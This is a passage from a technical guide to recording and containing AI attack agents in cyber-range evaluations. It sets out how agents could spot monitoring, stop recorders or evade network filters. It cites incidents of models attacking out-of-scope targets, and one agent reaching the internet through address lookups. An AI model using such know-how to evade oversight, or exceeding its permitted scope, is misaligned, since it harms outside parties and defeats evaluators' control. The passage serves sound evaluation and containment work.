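The attacker can also stop working. During several rounds of the same study, a fault made the attack tool perform poorly, and the researchers credited the defenders. They discovered the fault only after adding a defender that did nothing, which scored very well. From then on, they began each day with an attack on an undefended network. The Plain condition can provide the same check in a recording experiment if the evaluator looks at its results every day. If Plain suddenly fails everywhere, a broken tool or network is more likely than an observer effect.

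A provider may also update a model without changing its name. If most Plain runs come before the update and most Visible runs after it, the update will look like an effect of monitoring. TRACE can reduce this risk by running the conditions in a random order, and it records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported. A change in the reported name is a clear warning. If the name stays the same, the evaluator can compare early and late Plain runs, which should have similar scores if the model hasn't changed.

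Shared load can distort the results in either direction. If a recorded range and a Plain range run on the same physical host, the recorder may slow both and shrink the difference between them. If the evaluator runs one condition in busy hours and another at night, the results may show a difference that the instrumentation did not cause. Anthropic noticed that its coding scores varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers answered more slowly at busy times, though it did not measure the effect. The evaluator can look for the problem by checking whether Plain commands take longer when more ranges are running, or whether model response times differ between conditions. The number of ranges running at once should therefore be the same for every block.

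The last mistake is to measure the outcome with the tool under test. Suppose an agent completes 20 steps in every condition. The transcript and copied packets confirm 18 of them, and only the real recorder shows the other two. If the evaluator counts every step that any source confirms, the runs with the real recorder score 20 and the Plain runs score 18, although the agents did equally well. The evaluator can detect this error by rescoring all the runs using only the common record, which removes the difference.

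An agent can also cause gaps in the record. In an early version of the range used by Nyberg and colleagues, a defender's command to isolate a machine also cut off that machine's alerts. An attacking agent that changes a firewall rule could cut off a recorder in the same way, perhaps without intending to. The agent's later steps would then be missing from the recorder's data but still present in the copied packets.

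## Reducing the distortion without losing the record

The evaluator should leave a sensor in the range if a real target would have it. Anything the evaluator adds for their own use should run where the agent cannot reach it. On the file server in the ten-host range, the evaluator can therefore keep a common monitoring product but should remove the research recorder and its settings file. None of the monitoring needs to stay on the agent's Kali machine.

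Moving a recorder out of the agent's reach also protects the record. An agent that gains administrator rights can stop a recorder on the same machine, or read and delete its files. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a sandbox in which each agent works in a small virtual machine without a network card, and all recording happens outside that machine. Software on the physical host starts the commands, makes the outside connections and collects the finished files, and it keeps a signed record of each action.

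The price is a thin record. If the agent runs a script that starts a hundred commands, the record contains one command and whatever crossed the machine's boundary. Evaluators add recorders to ranges partly to see inside such scripts, so most of them will need a mixture of methods:

| Change | Route it closes or narrows | Evidence it loses | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-side eBPF for containers | Visible signs | Some certainty about file names | List processes inside a container as administrator; trigger known events |
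| Hypervisor introspection | Visible signs, except pauses | Events between readings; data that analysts cannot interpret | Start known processes and look for them in the results; time the pauses from outside |
| Copied network traffic | All three routes, on the machines themselves | Activity within a machine; encrypted content | Compare the switch's packet count with the recording |
| Separate management network | Visible signs; attacks on the recording system | None, if every recorder can use it | Scan from every machine with administrator rights |
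| Filtering at capture | Overhead | Every discarded event | Try to reconstruct a scripted attack from the filtered record |
| Delayed log shipping | Overhead and log traffic during the run | Records lost in a crash; live warnings | Number the records and look for gaps |
| Spare processor and memory | Overhead | None | Repeat the overhead benchmark |
| Limits in steps or adjusted time | The effect of overhead on the score | None, but scores are harder to compare with older ones | Count the runs and commands that reach each limit |

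### Recording from outside the machine

An eBPF recorder for containers can keep its logging program on the host, where the agent cannot see it. The recorder still slows the agent's program, because it runs in the shared kernel whenever that program makes a traced system call.

The record can also be wrong. Houssel and colleagues point out that the details of a system call may change between the recorder reading them and the kernel acting on them, which would leave the wrong file name in the log. In Linux 6.14, 282 of the 407 system calls (69%) take information in a form that allows this. Recorders attached to the kernel's security checks are more reliable, because the kernel has made its own copy of the details by the time those checks run. But earlier research on Linux 4.3 found that some ways of passing data between programs skipped the checks, and kernel developers have closed only some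 of the gaps.

Containers are also weaker barriers than virtual machines, since a flaw in the shared kernel affects every container, and an agent in a range is there to find flaws. An evaluator can put the containers inside a virtual machine and run the recorder in that machine, outside the containers. Breaking out of a container could then give an agent access to the recorder, but not to the physical host.

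A full virtual machine has its own kernel, so to record it from outside, the hypervisor has to read its memory, a method called introspection. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), researchers often choose outside observation because software in the machine can hardly detect it. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls introspection invisible even to an attacker who controls the machine's kernel. The program that reads the memory is hidden because it never enters the machine, but its side effects can be detected. The hypervisor may have to pause the machine to get a consistent picture, and a clock elsewhere on the network can reveal the pause. The hypervisor can instead react to individual events by intercepting access to chosen pages (blocks) of memory, but *A Low-overhead Kernel Object Monitoring Approach for Virtual Machine Introspection* (2019)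 notes that this adds overhead.

Interpreting the memory is the harder problem. A program inside the machine can get a list of processes from the operating system. The hypervisor has only bytes, so the analyst must know where that version of the kernel keeps its list and which bytes of each entry hold the name. Researchers call this the semantic gap. Analysts have traditionally bridged it with hand-made rules or by examining the memory themselves, according to *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025). A kernel update can break such rules, so the evaluator should test them on every disk image in the range.

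Readings at intervals also miss short events. If the hypervisor reads the memory every T seconds, its chance of catching a process that runs for d seconds (with d shorter than T) is:

d / T

If introspection takes a reading every ten minutes, a six-second password test has a 1% chance of appearing in one. Introspection is therefore better at finding lasting changes, such as a backdoor that is still running, than at giving a full history of the attack.

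Some rented cloud machines are confidential virtual machines, whose hardware prevents the hypervisor from reading their memory. Qu and colleagues got around this for one Arm design by placing the memory reader in a trusted layer beneath the virtual machine. It detected a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's activity), but they tested it on a simulated processor.

Copying packets at the virtual switch avoids these problems, but it misses traffic between two containers on the same machine and can't capture the readable content of encrypted connections. For most encrypted web traffic, Ghosh's system records only the host, port and server name. Decrypting everything would require a proxy, which would break programs that accept only one particular certificate. An evaluator can often manage without the content, because the transcript and the servers' ordinary logs cover much of the same activity.

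The recordings then need a route to the evaluator. A separate management network hides the collection server only if the range's own machines have no connection to it. A second network card on the file server would give the agent another visible sign of monitoring and a path to the evaluator's systems. The attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* went after the management network when it could not reach its intended targets. Recorders on the host, in the hypervisor and at the switch can send their data over the management network without connecting the range's machines to it.

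### Recording less, or sending it later

Filtering at capture reduces the slowdown, as the overhead benchmarks showed, but nobody can recover the discarded events. To test a filter, the evaluator can record one scripted attack in full, apply the filter to a copy and try to reconstruct each step. If the filter removes the failed logins, for example, it is too strict for a study of password guessing.

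With delayed log shipping, a sensor stores its records on the machine and sends them after the run. This removes the constant connection to the collection server and leaves the network free during a large scan. However, the records take up disk space, and the agent might find them. A crash can also destroy records that are still in memory. After the run, the evaluator should let the sensor finish writing before copying the disk and deleting the machine.

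Sensors that belong to the simulated company should keep their normal schedule. A commercial product that never contacts its server would look broken.

### Making room for the recorder

When some overhead is unavoidable, the evaluator can provide extra capacity to absorb it. Anthropic recommends setting both a guaranteed amount of resources for each task and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The gap between them should be wide enough for short bursts of use, but narrow enough that scores at the two settings differ only by noise. The Terminal-Bench team followed this method for version 4.0. They ran tasks with ample resources, then chose settings that did not affect the scores. That version has fewer timeouts and errors, although the team also repaired some tasks and removed others.

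A virtual machine usually has a fixed amount of memory, so the evaluator should add the recorder's peak use to what the machine needs without it. If the file server needs 2,000 megabytes and the recorder peaks at 300, the machine should have at least 2,300. Recorders outside the machine also need their own resources. A packet recorder uses the physical host's processor, so it should have cores that the range does not share.

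Too much spare capacity would make the test easier, for example by letting the agent crack more passwords. Anthropic accepted a limit of three times the specified resources because the scores did not differ significantly, but an equivalence test would be a better basis for that decision.

The evaluator can also change what the harness counts towards a run's limit. A turn in Inspect is one response from the model, so a slow scan uses no more turns than a fast one. But a limit on turns alone could let a run continue for days, and it favours models that issue several commands in one response.

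Inspect can also limit working time, which excludes time spent waiting for a busy model server or for somebody to approve a command. This limit doesn't correct for a slow recorder, because a running command counts as work however long it takes. AISI warns that Inspect can undercount working time when background programs continue during a wait, and advises setting a clock limit as well.

A direct correction is to lengthen the clock limit. For a limit T, a share f of the run spent on commands and a slowdown s, the adjusted limit is:

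T × (1 + f × s)

With the earlier figures of 30% and 10%, the four-hour limit becomes 240 × 1.03 = 247.2 minutes, and the limit for each command becomes 300 × 1.10 = 330 seconds. Calculating f separately for each model is fairer, because models differ in how much time they spend on commands. If the prompt mentions time limits, its wording should be the same in every run, since some models plan around the limits.

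### Hidden recorders and visible sensors

Concealing the monitoring is most justified when a test measures propensity, meaning what an agent tends to do, because this depends heavily on what the agent believes about its surroundings. Recording from outside the agent's environment leaves it fewer clues that it is being tested.

Working around monitoring is part of an attacker's skill. A range without visible sensors doesn't test that skill, and its scores apply best to companies that have no sensors either. When an evaluation measures how readily defenders would notice an attack, the production sensors are part of the test.

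Removing every sign of monitoring can also make a network look artificial, because real companies usually have log services, monitoring accounts and security software. Ghosh's virtual machine is an extreme case, since programs inside it find no network connection except the machine's internal one. Disguising a well-known monitoring product carries a similar risk, because a false name gives an agent good reason to suspect a test, while the product's presence alone is weak evidence of one.

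A sensible compromise is to hide signs of the evaluator while still letting the agent see that it might be watched. The evaluator removes run numbers, attack plans and their own name from what the agent can see, but keeps the equipment a company's security team would ordinarily use. The four-condition comparison can test whether this changes the agent's behaviour.

The agent should still be told the rules of the task. Telling it that everything outside the listed networks was out of scope sharply reduced unsanctioned attacks in AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Such a rule may remind the agent that somebody set the task, but making the range feel more natural by leaving the rule out isn't worth the added risk of these attacks.

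### Keeping the agent contained

Evaluators can use recordings to explain a run afterwards, but they also need containment to limit the harm an agent can do during it. AISI says that its security team found the suspicious traffic in the July incident through general monitoring, and that a system built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It is now adding such a system and building finer network controls into its ranges, which it hopes will keep them realistic. Its evaluators must now justify internet access instead of having it by default.

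Sending records from the agent's machine can be delayed only if nobody needs them during the run. The evaluator needs to see the transcript and all traffic leaving the range in real time. Both can be captured outside the agent's machine, so making the recording less noticeable to the agent is largely compatible with strong containment.

The network controls also belong outside, on the physical host. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment that kept all its agents in virtual machines, so that even an agent with full control of its virtual machine could not directly change the host's firewall. The controls have to cover every kind of traffic. Ghosh cites a case in which an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through the internet's address lookup system, which the network filter did not cover. Permitted websites need checking too, because some will fetch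 pages or pass on data for their users.

Live monitoring can bring back the interference that the evaluator has just removed. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 0.5% of permitted commands. In a run of 500 commands, it would make 2.5 such mistakes on average, and about 92% of runs would contain at least one:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that a commercial monitor for coding agents catches 93% of severe failures, wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions and adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. Its error rate could be much higher in a cyber range, where most of what the agent is supposed to do would be alarming anywhere else. A range monitor should give more weight to an action's target. Exploiting the file server is part of the task, but creating an account on a public website probably isn't. The firewall is still necessary because even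 this monitor misses 7% of severe failures.

AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect describes reviews after a command has executed but before the model receives the output. A reviewer can end the run at that point, but the command has already had its effect. Requiring approval before a command executes can prevent harm, but the wait may be long. In Ghosh's system, a connection to an unlisted site waits up to two minutes for a person to decide, which would use up to 40% of a 300-second command limit.

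Some monitors are language models, and Brömme (2026) warns in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* that hostile text in the material they read can mislead them. An agent's commands and downloads are full of text that the evaluator does not control, which is another reason not to depend on a single monitor.

Ghosh's system stops the virtual machine if it cannot save a required record. This is a good rule for outside connections, but applying it to process records in a range could bias the results. Recorders tend to lose events when activity is most intense, so the runs stopped early would often be those with the most vigorous attacks.

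### The ten-host range redesigned

A mixed arrangement for the ten-host range might look like this:

| Part of the range | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kali machine | Research recorder | Transcript, copied packets and a copy of the disk after the run |
| File server | Research recorder and log forwarder | A common monitoring product that records but does not block |
| Two web servers | Research recorder | Containers in one virtual machine, with an eBPF recorder outside the containers |
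| Other six machines | Research recorder | The sensors and logs that a real company would have there |
| Log collection | A server with the evaluator's name on its certificate | The simulated company's own log server; a separate management network for the evaluator |
| Hypervisor | A reading every ten minutes | One reading at the end of the run, and another if the live monitor raises an alert |
| Names and files | Run numbers and an attack plan | Ordinary company names; run numbers only in the harness |
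| Outside connections | Recorded at the switch | Recorded at the switch, checked live and limited by the host's firewall |

If commands are now 4% slower instead of 10%, the adjusted time limits are about 243 minutes for the run and 312 seconds for each command. The company's log server is a legitimate target, so the evaluator has to decide in advance whether breaking into it earns credit.

The new arrangement loses some detail. If the agent runs a short program on one of the six other machines, and it prints and sends nothing, there may be no record of what the program read. That is acceptable if the score depends on which machines the agent took over. If a step can only be confirmed inside a machine, the service involved can often log it, as a company's database would.

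The evaluator can also make a few extra runs with the old, heavy recording to study how the attacks work, and leave those runs out of the score. The evaluator will rely more on the transcript for the scored runs, and so may want to raise Inspect's 10-megabyte limit on command output, which AISI made adjustable.

After the redesign, the evaluator repeats the audit and the overhead benchmark, and then runs a known solution to check that the attack still works. AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, a package for building such tests, keeps the evaluation and its infrastructure in separate configuration files, so the evaluator can change a recorder without touching the task.

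### What an evaluation report should disclose

Small differences between scores mean little if the set-ups differ. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps of less than 3 percentage points on coding-agent leaderboards until evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. For a cyber range, the report should include:

- every recorder and security product, with its location, version and settings, and whether it belonged to the simulated company or to the evaluator;
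- what an agent could see of them from another host, from an ordinary account and as an administrator;
- the slowdown and log loss in scripted tests, including the slowest commands;
- the processor time and memory available to each machine, and how many ranges shared a physical host;
- the limits on turns, time and individual commands, how often agents reached them, and the version of the harness;
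- every action that a defence, a monitor or a person blocked or delayed, and every run that they stopped;
- the agent's internet access, any safety filters that were off, and the rules in its prompt;
- refusals, remarks about monitoring or testing, and excluded runs, with the results calculated both with and without those runs;
- the result of any comparison with and without instrumentation, and how large an effect it could have missed, or a statement that nobody made one.

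The harness version is easy to overlook, but in October 2026 alone, AISI changed how Inspect counts overlapping waits in working time and fixed a fault that had let agents' commands bypass the transcript. Prompts need the same care. AISI disclosed that errors in some of its July prompts had led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope.

The report should describe gaps in the record precisely. In a conceptual, untested proposal, Brömme separates events that working recorders did not capture from events whose status is unknown because a recorder may have failed. If the file server's recorder worked throughout and captured no deletion of logs, the report can state that no deletion was recorded, though this doesn't prove that none took place. If the recorder was down for seven minutes, the report should state that it is unknown whether logs were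 deleted during that time. It should also mention clocks that disagreed, records that arrived late and conflicts between sources.

The evaluator can add a match rate to this account, which is the share of deliberately triggered events that were recorded. If the evaluator triggers two known events on each of the ten machines at the start of a run and two more at the end, 40 records should arrive. If 38 do, the match rate is 95%. Brömme cautions that this rate does not show that the rest of the record is complete.

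The report should state which records the evaluator has kept, because new questions may arise later. After the July incident, AISI searched around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

If the full report is published, a future model could learn the range's machine names and sensor settings from it and recognise them in a test. The public version can describe these details only by type, while independent reviewers receive the complete configuration. AISI has said it intends to work with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of the July incident.
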